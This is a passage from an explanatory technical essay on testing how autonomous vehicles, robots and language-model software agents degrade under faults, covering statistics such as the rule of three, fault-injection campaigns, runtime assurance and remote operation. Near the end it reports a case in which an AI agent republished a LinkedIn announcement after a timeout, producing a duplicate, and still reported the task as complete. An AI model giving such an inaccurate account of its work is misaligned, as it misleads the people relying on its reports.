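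Retention also doesn't measure harm. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether the robot finished its task, so a robot that fails by putting the mug down and stopping scores the same as one that throws it. Testers therefore need a separate curve for harmful outcomes.

### How long each step takes

Suppose a car's front radar fails. The car detects the fault after 0.3 seconds, begins its fallback after 0.8 seconds and stops on the shoulder after 9 seconds. These are its time to detect, time to begin fallback and time to reach a stable state, all measured from the fault. They matter relative to a deadline, for which ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, uses the fault-tolerant time interval. This is roughly how long a fault can last before it may cause a hazardous event.

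Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out the faults that the system misses. For example, a monitor that finds 90 out of 100 faults in 0.2 seconds each and misses the other 10 has an average detection time of 0.2 seconds. A better monitor that also finds the 10 difficult faults, after 3 seconds each, has an average of 0.48 seconds. The share of all faults that the system detects before the deadline is a safer measure because missed faults lower it.

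Measuring recovery takes at least three numbers: how long the system takes to resume work, how much of its function returns, and how often it fails again soon afterwards. A car that rejoins traffic but stops again minutes later has hardly recovered. Researchers have measured this stage least. Kröger and Brettin knew of no earlier work that examined a car's return to normal traffic in the way they did, and Chen and colleagues leave recovery time to future versions of their benchmark.

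### Transferability

ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how likely a driver is to avoid harm by reacting in time. Because a driverless vehicle has no driver to react, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute called transferability. This is the chance that the vehicle transfers control from its main driving system to its fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition before the deadline, without creating new hazards.

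Under the proposal, a figure such as "99% transferable" counts as evidence only if it comes with the part of the operational design domain it covers, the type of fault, the scene when the fault occurred, the kind of minimal risk manoeuvre, and the deadline. Testers also record the three times described above, where the vehicle stopped, the success rate with its confidence interval, the number of trials, and what they counted as a failure.

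A complete claim might be that, after losing its front radar at 100 kilometres an hour, a car safely reached the shoulder within 15 seconds in 297 of 300 trials on a dry motorway in daylight, with light traffic and a free shoulder. The success rate is 99%, but Shinde and colleagues grade vehicles on the lower confidence bound, which is about 97.4% here.

The grades run from T0, a seamless transfer with full backup, to T3, no workable fallback. A vehicle's grade on the road can differ from the grade its design suggests. A car designed to reach the shoulder might merit T1, but where parked lorries block the shoulder it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. If the two grades differ by one, the manufacturer must qualify the claim, test further or exclude such roads. If they differ by two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the design or the domain changes.

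Transferability is a framework, not an experiment, and it has no agreed numerical thresholds, so two manufacturers' grades are not yet comparable. The definition requires the vehicle to finish its fallback in time, but one set of example criteria checks only that it starts in time. A car that began to pull over promptly but stopped five seconds too late could meet those criteria. They would be more useful if they required the fallback to finish in time.

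Shinde and colleagues pair transferability with a measure called predictability, which concerns people outside the vehicle. Part of predictability is another deadline, by which the vehicle must make its intention clear. If a cyclist must commit to a course in 4 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the vehicle has 2.5 seconds. An otherwise safe fallback can still fail this test by swerving without a signal.

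### The rule of three

Suppose a car completes its fallback in all 300 trials. Its failure rate in the trials is zero, but its true failure rate probably isn't. Let p be the true probability of failure on each demand (each occasion that calls for the fallback). If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

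(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, so the strongest claim they support is "below 1% per demand". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations.

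| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 2 million | About 6 million |

These trial counts are minimums. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the bound to object detection by laser scanner, notes that any failure raises the number needed. With one failure, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 475 trials.

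Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A car whose true failure rate is one in 200 demands, half what a 1% limit allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers can instead plan for some failures and estimate the failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of trials needed to estimate that rate to within a chosen margin. For this car and a margin of half a percentage point, the number is about 770.

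The same reasoning applies to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives the stopping rule in the ISO 21448 standard. To show at 95% confidence that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in 10 million kilometres, a vehicle must drive about 30 million kilometres without any hazardous behaviour. If it occurs and is serious enough, the developers have to change the system and begin a new test.

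For rare, severe hazards, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers a case where the vehicle ahead swerves around a car stopped between two lanes. Drivers meet this about once in 50 hours. To keep the risk of severe injury within its limit, the automated car may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. The paper estimates that testing this would take about 2 million clean trials and concludes that this is infeasible on the road or on a track. Even 2 million clean trials would give only about 63% confidence by the calculation above.

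### Which trials count

Counting independent trials requires care. If a laser scanner takes ten readings a second, 300 readings cover half a minute on one street in one kind of weather, which is closer to one trial than to 300. Repeating the same radar fault on the same dry track is only slightly better. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials on each model for each disturbance at each severity level, but these were five runs of each of 40 tasks, so they provide less evidence about performance on a new task than trials on 200 separate tasks would.

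The mix of trials also has to resemble real use. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that even complete coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs. Counting the bugs that testers fix has a similar problem, because the count doesn't show how often each bug would cause a failure. They cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing hundreds of them would make little difference to users.

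*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends re-weighting test results by how often each condition occurs in use, where those frequencies are known. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 trials in fog and 1 of 100 in clear weather. The raw failure rate is 5.5%. If 5% of real trips are in fog and the rest are in clear weather, the failure rate in use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%.

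Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, although rare failures still need very many runs. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, list importance sampling as a partial remedy. The simulator produces dangerous conditions far more often than they really occur, and the analyst gives each of those runs less weight to compensate. This requires knowing the true frequencies and having an accurate simulator, and Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous way to turn a simulator's degree of realism into a figure for risk.

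### Failures that come together

Consider a car with three safeguards. It detects 99% of faults. When it does, the driver takes over in time on 90% of occasions. If the driver doesn't, the car tries to stop by itself and succeeds 99% of the time. A demand ends badly if the car misses the fault, or if it detects the fault but both the takeover and the stop fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is:

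0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

Now put the car in fog. The driver can't see the road well enough to take over safely, and the cameras can't find the shoulder. Suppose takeover and stopping each fail half the time:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

Even this figure assumes that, within the fog, one failure doesn't make the other more likely. If the driver and the cameras both fail in the same dense patches, the figure approaches 50%.

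Testing the parts separately can miss all of this. Suppose 2% of demands happen in fog, and stopping never fails in clear weather. Two teams test in a representative mix of weather and correctly report 99% success for stopping and 90% for takeover. Multiplying their failure rates predicts that both will fail on 0.1% of detected faults. But in fog each fails half the time, so the real figure is 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.5%, five times higher. Engineers who rely on the averages would also focus on the wrong part, because nearly all the risk comes from missed faults in the calculation that assumes independence, but from the fallback in fog.

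The remedy is to run the whole chain in conditions that might affect several parts at once, which needn't take many trials. Ten complete runs in fog have about a 95% chance of including at least one that ends badly, while 300 runs in representative weather would include only about six in fog. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that subsystems that perform well separately can be ineffective together.

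Independence matters just as much when designers rely on redundant parts. For the car stopped between lanes, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* proposes separate radar, camera and laser channels, with emergency braking when at least two of the three signal for it. If the channels fail independently, each may fail about once in 2,450 encounters and the system will still meet its limit of once in 2 million. Testing each channel to that level takes roughly 7,300 clean trials, far fewer than testing the whole system to its limit would take. But the paper describes the channels as only "(mostly) independent". If heavy spray blinded two of them together once in 100,000 encounters, the system would exceed its limit twentyfold. The framework trains the channels on separate data to make shared failures less likely, and assumes that other monitors catch extreme weather, but both measures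 need their own tests.

Failures can also spread between machines. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes a feedback loop in robot swarms, where a failed robot becomes an obstacle. Its neighbours spend longer getting around it, so they are more likely to fail nearby, which makes the obstacle bigger. Remote staff can become a shared weak point if many vehicles need help at once. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If a thousand identical cars each fail once in a thousand demands, the failures might be scattered, or a single condition such as fog might stop all the cars at once.

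### Faults that nobody foresaw

The trials described so far test only faults and conditions that someone thought of. Resilience engineering studies how organisations and machines cope with surprise. David Woods, a leading researcher in the field, uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when a surprise pushes it past its limits. He assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, so surprises will keep occurring.

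In practice, people often do the stretching. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on Woods's idea, describes operators who face a completely new failure, work out what to do as it happens, and change the system until it works again. On this view, a company could remove its operators, improve its score on every listed fault, and end up with a more brittle service.

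How much this matters for testing depends on whether good results on listed faults predict good results on unlisted ones. There is some reason to think they do, since one response can cover many causes. A robot that slows whenever its sensors disagree, for example, doesn't need to know why they disagree. The data from Chen and colleagues are less encouraging. The model OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its success when its instructions contained distracting extra clauses, but 64% to 67% under other disturbances to its instructions. A tester who had left the extra clauses off the list would have seen no sign of that failure in the other results.

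One reply is boundary search, in which a program looks for the places where a system's performance changes quickly and concentrates its trials there, instead of working through a fixed list. If a car stops safely with 100 metres of visibility and fails with 20, the program tries 60 and keeps halving the gap. Six trials narrow the gap to just over a metre, provided there is only one boundary and each trial gives a clear answer. This is an efficient way to find a sharp drop in performance like robot B's. But the program needs a representative model of the system, as the Department of Defense notes, and it varies only the factors in that model. Sparrow and colleagues support efficient searching for problem areas but concede that it may not be sufficient. The share of trials that fail also doesn't estimate the failure rate in use, because the program looks for failures.

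Randomised scenarios help test combinations of conditions. Ten factors with ten settings each produce 10 billion combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions. A generator that varies weather, lighting, traffic and faults together will produce cases that no engineer would have written down, but it still draws from ranges that engineers chose. If nobody included flooded roads, a million random scenarios will contain none. A failure rate from such trials applies to the generator's mix of conditions, and Sparrow and colleagues argue that the real mix is likely to be unknown for autonomous systems.

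Only monitoring after release can reveal a fault that no one's model includes. It also detects changes in how a system is used. The Department of Defense gives the example of a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Monitoring has statistical limits, because a software update can change the failure rate and make earlier hours of operation a poor guide. Its greater drawback is that it detects a fault only after someone has encountered it.

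The three methods therefore reduce the problem that Woods describes but do not remove it, so safety also depends on how quickly a company responds to faults after release. In a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours appears about once a day. If the company takes a month to notice the first case and withdraw the robots, people are exposed to the fault about 30 times, compared with about once if it takes a day.

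## Fault injection in vehicles and robots

A company can reduce the number of faults it meets after release by causing as many as possible beforehand. Suppose engineers are planning a campaign, which is a series of fault-injection tests, for a self-driving delivery van that travels at up to 50 kilometres an hour and uses cameras, a radar and a laser scanner (lidar).

### Choosing the faults

Each fault needs a description exact enough for another team to repeat it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should lead to. For the van, one fault might be a lidar that repeats its last image for 5 seconds, starting when a parked car is 30 metres ahead. The severity would be a total loss of new data, and the hazard would be a likely collision with the parked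 car. The same format works for faults outside the sensors. The framework's own tests inject bad orders, such as a route that skips a checkpoint or crosses a restricted area.

The engineers also have to decide what the van must still be able to do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that a vehicle that drives on after a fault needs different working equipment from one that only has to stop. The equipment needed also depends on the direction of travel. A van that has lost its right-side sensor may still be fit to drive straight ahead, but not to pull over to the right.

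Engineers can start from the list of faults in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the faults of outward-facing sensors by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. The paper's free toolkit has 94 routines that imitate such faults (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), with four levels of severity.

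A good response to a fault depends partly on how long the fault lasts. A permanent fault, such as a cracked lens, lasts until someone repairs it. A transient fault, such as one corrupted image after an electrical disturbance, happens once and goes away, so the van can usually ignore it or restart the affected part. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because of a loose connector, and is easy to miss. Suppose the van raises an alarm only after half a second without lidar data, so that it doesn't stop for every brief gap. If a connector broke contact for 0.4 seconds in every second, the van would lose 40% of its lidar data without raising the alarm.

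A dead sensor makes an easy test because the van's computer can detect that the data has stopped. Wrong readings that look normal make a harder one. A radar signal that bounces off a crash barrier can produce a ghost vehicle, and a slow processor can deliver a list of objects that is already out of date. If a bump in a car park leaves the radar pointing 2 degrees to one side, the radar will place a vehicle 100 metres ahead about 3.5 metres from its true position (100 × tan 2°), roughly the width of a lane. Its readings are still sharp and on time, so it passes its self-check. The van can find the fault only by comparing the radar with another source, such as a camera, and a disagreement between two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Possenti and colleagues note that software that merges data from several sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so nobody knows to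 repair it.

### From a fault-free run to the test track

The engineers first run every scenario without a fault. If the van fails to overtake a cyclist in 3 of 100 fault-free runs, then 5 failures in 100 with a dirty camera are weak evidence that the dirt made overtaking less reliable. Fault-free runs also reveal false alarms, since any emergency stop for a reported fault in these runs is a mistake. The engineers then repeat each scenario with the same simulated traffic and add only the fault.

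The cheapest way to inject faults is to alter recordings from real drives, as Possenti and colleagues do. Recordings are good for testing whether software detects a fault, but they can't test how the van responds, because the recorded data stays the same however hard the van brakes. To test the response, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which the van's actions change what its sensors receive next. They can also time the fault for a more dangerous moment. A lidar that freezes on an empty, straight road may do no harm, but the same fault halfway through a turn across traffic could cause a crash.

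The next step, hardware-in-the-loop testing, is to run the driving software on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry, still connected to a simulated world. This can expose delays and processor errors that don't appear on a desktop machine. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) sent simulated camera images to a small on-board computer ten times a second and received driving commands back 100 times a second. They could delay images until the software discarded them, shift the cameras from their true positions, or flip individual bits in the processor. The table gives the share of successful runs when some camera images were lost.

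| Images lost | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

This fault caused nearly half the runs to fail during overtaking, but a tester who injected it only while the car followed another vehicle would have concluded that the system degrades gracefully.

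Track tests come last because they are slow and can damage the van. Engineers unplug the lidar, cover a lens or loosen a mounting. They concentrate on cases where performance dropped sharply in simulation or where the simulation is hard to trust, such as braking on wet leaves.

Each run gets separate scores for whether the van detected the fault in time, responded as required, and ended in an acceptable state. Four invented runs show why all three scores are necessary.

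| Injected fault | Detection | Response | Final state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar unplugged | After 0.1 seconds | Slowed and pulled over | In a parking bay | Pass |
| Lidar image frozen | After 2.4 seconds | Braked hard | In its lane, just past a bend | Fail |
| Radar turned by 2 degrees | None | Drove on | At its destination | Fail |
| None | False alarm | Braked hard | In its lane | Fail |

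None of the four runs ended in a collision, so a tester who counted only crashes would have passed them all. The final state needs its own score because, as Kröger and Brettin stress, a stopped vehicle isn't always safe. The Department of Defense also recommends checking that the system logs each failure and gives people a clear error message. It advises automating these tests where possible and repeating them after software changes, which can undo earlier repairs.

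### Runtime assurance

Even a large campaign covers only some of the ways in which complicated driving software can go wrong. Runtime assurance is a way to limit the harm from the rest. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller, often a neural network, chooses the van's steering and speed.
2. A much simpler monitor estimates how close the van is to danger.
3. A switching rule sets the point at which the complex controller loses control.
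4. A simple backup then takes over, for example by braking to a stop.

The Department of Defense calls this arrangement a "wrapper" around the system. It is useful in testing as well as in service, because testers can try riskier manoeuvres when a backup is ready to take over.

Engineers can sometimes prove that such a system is safe without understanding the complex controller. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. Each time, it calculates whether the backup could still stop the van before an obstacle after the worst move the controller could make in the next tenth of a second. If so, the controller stays in charge until the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. If the van can stop in time at the start, it can therefore still do so at the next check, and by the same reasoning at every check after that. The proof assumes nothing about the controller, so it holds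 even if the controller is badly trained or faulty.

It assumes that the monitor's estimate of the distance to the obstacle is accurate to within a stated error, that the brakes are at least as strong as the model says, and that the switch and backup work. If the monitor and the controller share a lidar and its image freezes, both receive the same wrong distance and the backup never takes over. A monitor with its own radar would avoid that problem. The boundary between safe and unsafe must also be defined. For one van and one parked car, a distance is enough to define it, but real traffic involves many moving objects, and the Department of Defense calls defining the boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge.

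### Switching while recovery is still possible

The backup is useful only if it takes over early enough. A van travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a braking rate a, needs this distance to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour), the van travels 7 metres during the half-second delay before the brakes act and another 14 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. The switch must therefore happen at least 21 metres from the obstacle. If the lidar can overestimate distances by 2 metres, the limit has to be 23 metres.

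Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes are half as effective. The van needs 7 + 28 = 35 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 21 metres, the van hits the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour. The monitor and the backup both work as designed, but the model of the brakes is wrong.

Switching at 35 metres in all weathers would prevent this, but it would also cause unnecessary emergency stops on dry roads, each of which could lead to a rear-end collision. Slowing down in the wet would be better, because at 10 metres per second the van can stop in about 19 metres even with the weaker brakes.

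Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of an evasive minimal risk manoeuvre at a T-junction. They varied the car's speed, the road's grip and the time left before a collision. Stopping and steering through the junction were almost equally difficult, and an intermediate "mitigation" mode covered only 1.9% of the feasible combinations. This suggests that a car that can no longer stop in time at such a junction will seldom have another good option. The result depends on the shape of the junction, and an empty lane alongside could give a car more room to steer. Ferreira and Fallahi cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that also found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way a vehicle stops affect safety after a fault.

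### The dependability cage

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) combined an on-board monitor, which they call a dependability cage, with a remote human operator. They developed the system in a German research project on parcel delivery, in which a van drives itself between stops while a postal worker delivers on foot.

The cage makes two checks. It uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone around the van, then counts the lidar points inside it. If there are more than a set number, the cage registers an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which falls in the dark or when something covers the lens. If either check fails, the cage triggers an emergency stop and alerts a control centre, where an operator can view live data from the van's sensors. The van is always in one of four modes.

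| Mode | Who controls the van | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The van | The van |
| Limited autonomous driving | The van, with a smaller safety distance | The van and the operator |
| Remote manual driving | The operator | The operator |
| Emergency stop | Nobody, until the operator chooses another mode | The operator |

The van can give up autonomy by itself, but only the operator can restore it.

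Limited autonomous driving is an unusual degraded mode because it relaxes a safety margin. Suppose the van stops because it can't pass a rubbish bin without the bin entering its safe zone. The operator judges from the camera image that there is enough room and reduces the required distance. The van then drives through slowly while the operator watches, ready to stop it. Safety in this mode depends on the operator's judgement and a working video link.

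Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the switching logic in a form that a model checker can verify. They argue that verifying it can guarantee the van stays safe while responsibility passes between it and the operator, provided that delays in the radio link and the sensors are negligible. This condition is demanding because a van moving at 14 metres per second covers more than 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. Verification also can't establish whether the cage's thresholds for obstacles and blurred images are right.

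The test scenario is a delivery round with three interruptions: a bin that partly blocks the road, a person playing with a ball, and leaves on the camera lens. The operator responds to the bin by switching to limited driving, and to the ball player by waiting until the road is clear. The operator cannot remove the leaves remotely, so they ask the postal worker to wipe the lens.

The team first used a one-eighth-scale model car on a laboratory track made of mats, then moved to PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on a test track in Brunswick. Sunlight interfered with PLUTO's lidars, which also produced far more data than the model car's single lidar, and PLUTO moved differently from the model. The team had to filter out ghost points and adjust the safe zone using data from new test drives. They then drove PLUTO towards a stationary object at speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second. The system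 detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". It also requested a stop when the team put a translucent bag over the camera.

If that phrase gives the distance left when the request was made, the request came far too late. A vehicle braking at 7 metres per second squared with no delay needs 1.8 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and almost 29 metres from 20 metres per second. The phrase may instead refer to a margin beyond the calculated stopping distance, but Aniculaesei and colleagues don't report where PLUTO stopped, which anyone repeating the test should measure first.

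The qualitative evaluation showed that the full chain can work, from detection through a remote decision to a restart, but it reported no failure rates, detection times or counts of unnecessary stops. The two checks also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. The collision requirement concerns stationary obstacles, and the team left less critical failures to future work. They also want the van to be able to slow down and steer around an obstacle under supervision, without making an emergency stop first.

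### When sensor data is too poor for a decision

The cage classifies a camera image as valid or invalid, but data too poor for one decision may be good enough for another. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (2021), Costello and Xu looked for the point at which a drone's sensors no longer support a sound decision.

In a simulation, an unarmed surveillance drone supports ground troops while a hostile aircraft flies straight towards it. The drone should withdraw when the aircraft is 20 nautical miles away, and it may return once the threat has passed. At 10 nautical miles, it should abandon the mission and flee. Leaving too early deprives the troops of information, and leaving too late could mean losing the drone.

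The drone tracks the aircraft with a radar and an infrared sensor. Each has random errors in horizontal angle, vertical angle and range, for six sources of error in total. Costello and Xu set the standard deviation of each error to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for the angles, nautical miles for the range). They ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations and measured how far the drone's combined estimate was from the aircraft's true position. They allowed an error of up to 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and 400 metres at 10, based on the opinion of four senior naval officers.

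For each distance, they then fitted an equation that predicts the position error from the six sensor errors. To allow for mistakes in the equations, they lowered the limits by about a tenth, to 727 and 363 metres. Setting all six sensor errors to the same value shows how the equations work.

| All six sensor errors | Predicted error at 20 nautical miles | Predicted error at 10 nautical miles | Decisions the sensors support |
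|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 metres | 266 metres | Withdraw and flee |
| 5 | 582 metres | 443 metres | Withdraw only |
| 6 | 804 metres | 620 metres | Neither |

A designer could use such a table to take decisions away from the drone one at a time as its sensors get worse. In this case, the drone would lose the more urgent decision first, so it might need to withdraw earlier and stay away.

Costello and Xu checked the equations against 25 new runs. The predictions were off by an average of about 6% at the longer distance and 9% at the shorter one. The worst was off by 30%, but every prediction that was off by more than 10% overestimated the position error, which is safer than underestimating it.

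The limits apply only to this scenario. The simulator used the same sequence of random draws in every run, so all 729 runs share a single pattern of noise. That might explain why both equations predict a better position estimate as the radar's range readings get worse. The errors also scatter randomly around the true value, so the combined track can partly average them out, which wouldn't work for a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction.

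The equations were not tested in flight, but Costello and Xu describe a related problem with an autonomous helicopter. A safety pilot had to take over at least twice because the helicopter was flying too close to trees. The test team then added a delay before the helicopter started moving, to give its computers more time to process the sensor data, and saw no further problems of this kind.

### When the remote link fails

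Both the cage's limited mode and remote driving rely on a radio link, so a campaign should inject faults into that link too. Engineers can cut the link, add delay, drop some data, or block the video while commands still get through. Partial failures matter because an operator might continue to steer by images that are a second old. For a complete loss, engineers should test whether the vehicle can reach an acceptable stop by itself.

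Braking in a straight line is the simplest fallback. Brettin and colleagues rejected it because simulations showed a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the vehicle braked no harder than a human driver would. The cause is the following driver's reaction time. At 14 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking, so a car following 15 metres behind will hit the vehicle if both brake equally hard.

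Other researchers have proposed reducing the vehicle's speed as the connection gets worse, or keeping a clear corridor ahead that is long enough for it to brake, though a corridor doesn't protect the vehicle from behind. Brettin and colleagues instead propose allowing remote operation only when the vehicle can stop safely by itself, using an on-board system built only for that purpose. Suppose a vehicle can drive itself on a motorway in dry weather, and its stopping system also works in rain but not in snow. When it starts to rain, a remote driver may take over, because the vehicle can still stop safely if the link fails. If it starts to snow, the remote driver is not allowed to continue, even if the connection is working well. An authority could therefore permit the vehicle in summer but not in winter.

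The main objection is that this gives up much of what makes remote operation attractive. Companies want remote drivers for the places that automation can't handle, and these are also the places where an automatic stop is hardest. Brettin and colleagues concede that the stopping system would count as Level 4 automation, since no driver is available if it fails. They reply that the radio link depends on masts and network traffic outside the manufacturer's control, whereas a manufacturer can design and test a stopping system. Stopping safely is also a narrower task than completing a journey. They accept that breaking the rule might be justified in an emergency, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

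The argument is sound for ordinary traffic, but the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that such a stopping system works somewhere like a busy construction site. One of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven vehicles. A fair test would cut the link at random moments throughout the permitted conditions and score every stop. It should also include rain that gradually turns to snow, because the rule protects people only if the vehicle or its operator notices that they have left those conditions.

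### What simulation and track results cannot establish

The fault-injection routines of Possenti and colleagues reproduce a fault's symptoms in the sensor's data, but not its physical cause. This works well for a dead pixel but is less convincing for a cracked lens that lets in moisture, because the crack and the condensation together scatter light in ways that neither would alone. The number of fault combinations also grows quickly. The toolkit's 94 routines form 4,371 pairs, or nearly 70,000 if each fault can have any of four severities, even with the timing fixed.

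Simulated substitutes for hardware fault tests can be least accurate where accuracy matters most. Because preparing hardware tests by hand is slow, Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write simulator scenarios that reproduce the effects of injected faults. They estimate that this cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The scenarios reproduced the main trends and correctly showed overtaking as the weak point, but they understated how often it failed. With 10% of images lost, overtaking succeeded 62.3% of the time in the scenarios, compared with 54.6% in the original hardware tests.

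Track tests restore real brakes, sunlight and sensor noise, but still exclude most of the public. An emergency stop on an empty track can't cause a rear-end collision, and a test operator who knows that a fault is coming will probably respond faster than one at the end of a quiet shift. PLUTO's team had to adjust their system when they moved from the laboratory to the track, and a move to city streets could require further changes.

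Fault injection also doesn't measure how often a fault occurs. Suppose trials establish that 2% of lidar failures end badly. If lidars fail once in 10,000 hours of driving, a bad outcome occurs once in 500,000 hours, but if salt and vibration make them fail once in 1,000 hours, it occurs once in 50,000. The injected faults are the same in both cases, and only records from vehicles in service can show which failure rate is right.

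## Fault injection in software agents built on language models

Engineers can test a software agent much as they test the van, by comparing runs with and without an injected fault. Most of these faults reach the agent through its tools, programs such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The agent's core is a language model, a program that generates text. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and its inputs. The framework (the ordinary software around the model) sends the request and adds the tool's reply to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests and replies.

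The model works only from the text its tools return, so it has no separate way to tell whether a tool is working correctly. An error message reveals a fault, but a database that silently returns half its rows gives no sign of one.

### What failing softly means for an agent

Suppose an agent has to pay 20 invoices and email the total to a manager, and the tool that reads invoices fails after the 14th. An agent that degrades gracefully keeps the 14 correct payments and reports which six invoices are unpaid and why, because if it just halted, the manager couldn't tell which suppliers had been paid. It doesn't repeat a payment when it can't tell whether the first attempt went through, and it asks a person when the next step needs information or authority it lacks.

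The order of actions matters too, because some are irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight. They reported the problem honestly, but too late. If they had checked for a seat first, the traveller could have kept the original booking.

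### A payment that times out

The agent now sends £480 to a supplier, and the payment service gives no reply within 30 seconds. The payment has gone through and only the confirmation is missing, but the agent can't detect this. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a request that times out may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without yet appearing in the records. The table shows the outcomes of four responses when the records show no payment.

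| Agent's response | Request never ran | Request still running | Payment made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it again | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Check the records, then send it again | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Stop and report that the outcome is unknown | Unpaid | Paid once | Paid once |
| Send it again with the same idempotency key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |

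Checking the records keeps the agent from repeating a payment only if the records are up to date. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. The agent listed the account's recent posts and then published again. The first request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as complete.

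An idempotency key avoids this by labelling one intended action, so that a service that has already acted on the label won't act on it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key built from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. The agent has to store and reuse the key, because recalculating it in a later time window would produce a new key and allow a second payment. Some services don't accept keys. For a payment through one of these, the agent can degrade gracefully by reporting that the outcome is unknown and asking a person to check with the bank.

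*RetryBench* scores an agent by replaying its choice in every hidden state that fits what the agent could observe. It does this because counting only duplicate payments would favour an agent that never retries, even when retrying is safe, and counting only completed payments would favour one that retries blindly and gets lucky. Blindly resending the £480 fails because it pays twice in two of the three states.

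### Faults that don't go away

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. It can change single characters, replace words, return the wrong type of data, return an error, delay a reply by 30 seconds or withhold it. To choose a mix of faults, they collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify the failures. About 91% of the faults in the resulting profile are permanent.

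Their experiment has 1,350 runs, or cells:

2 models × 3 frameworks × 3 conditions × 25 tasks × 3 repetitions = 1,350

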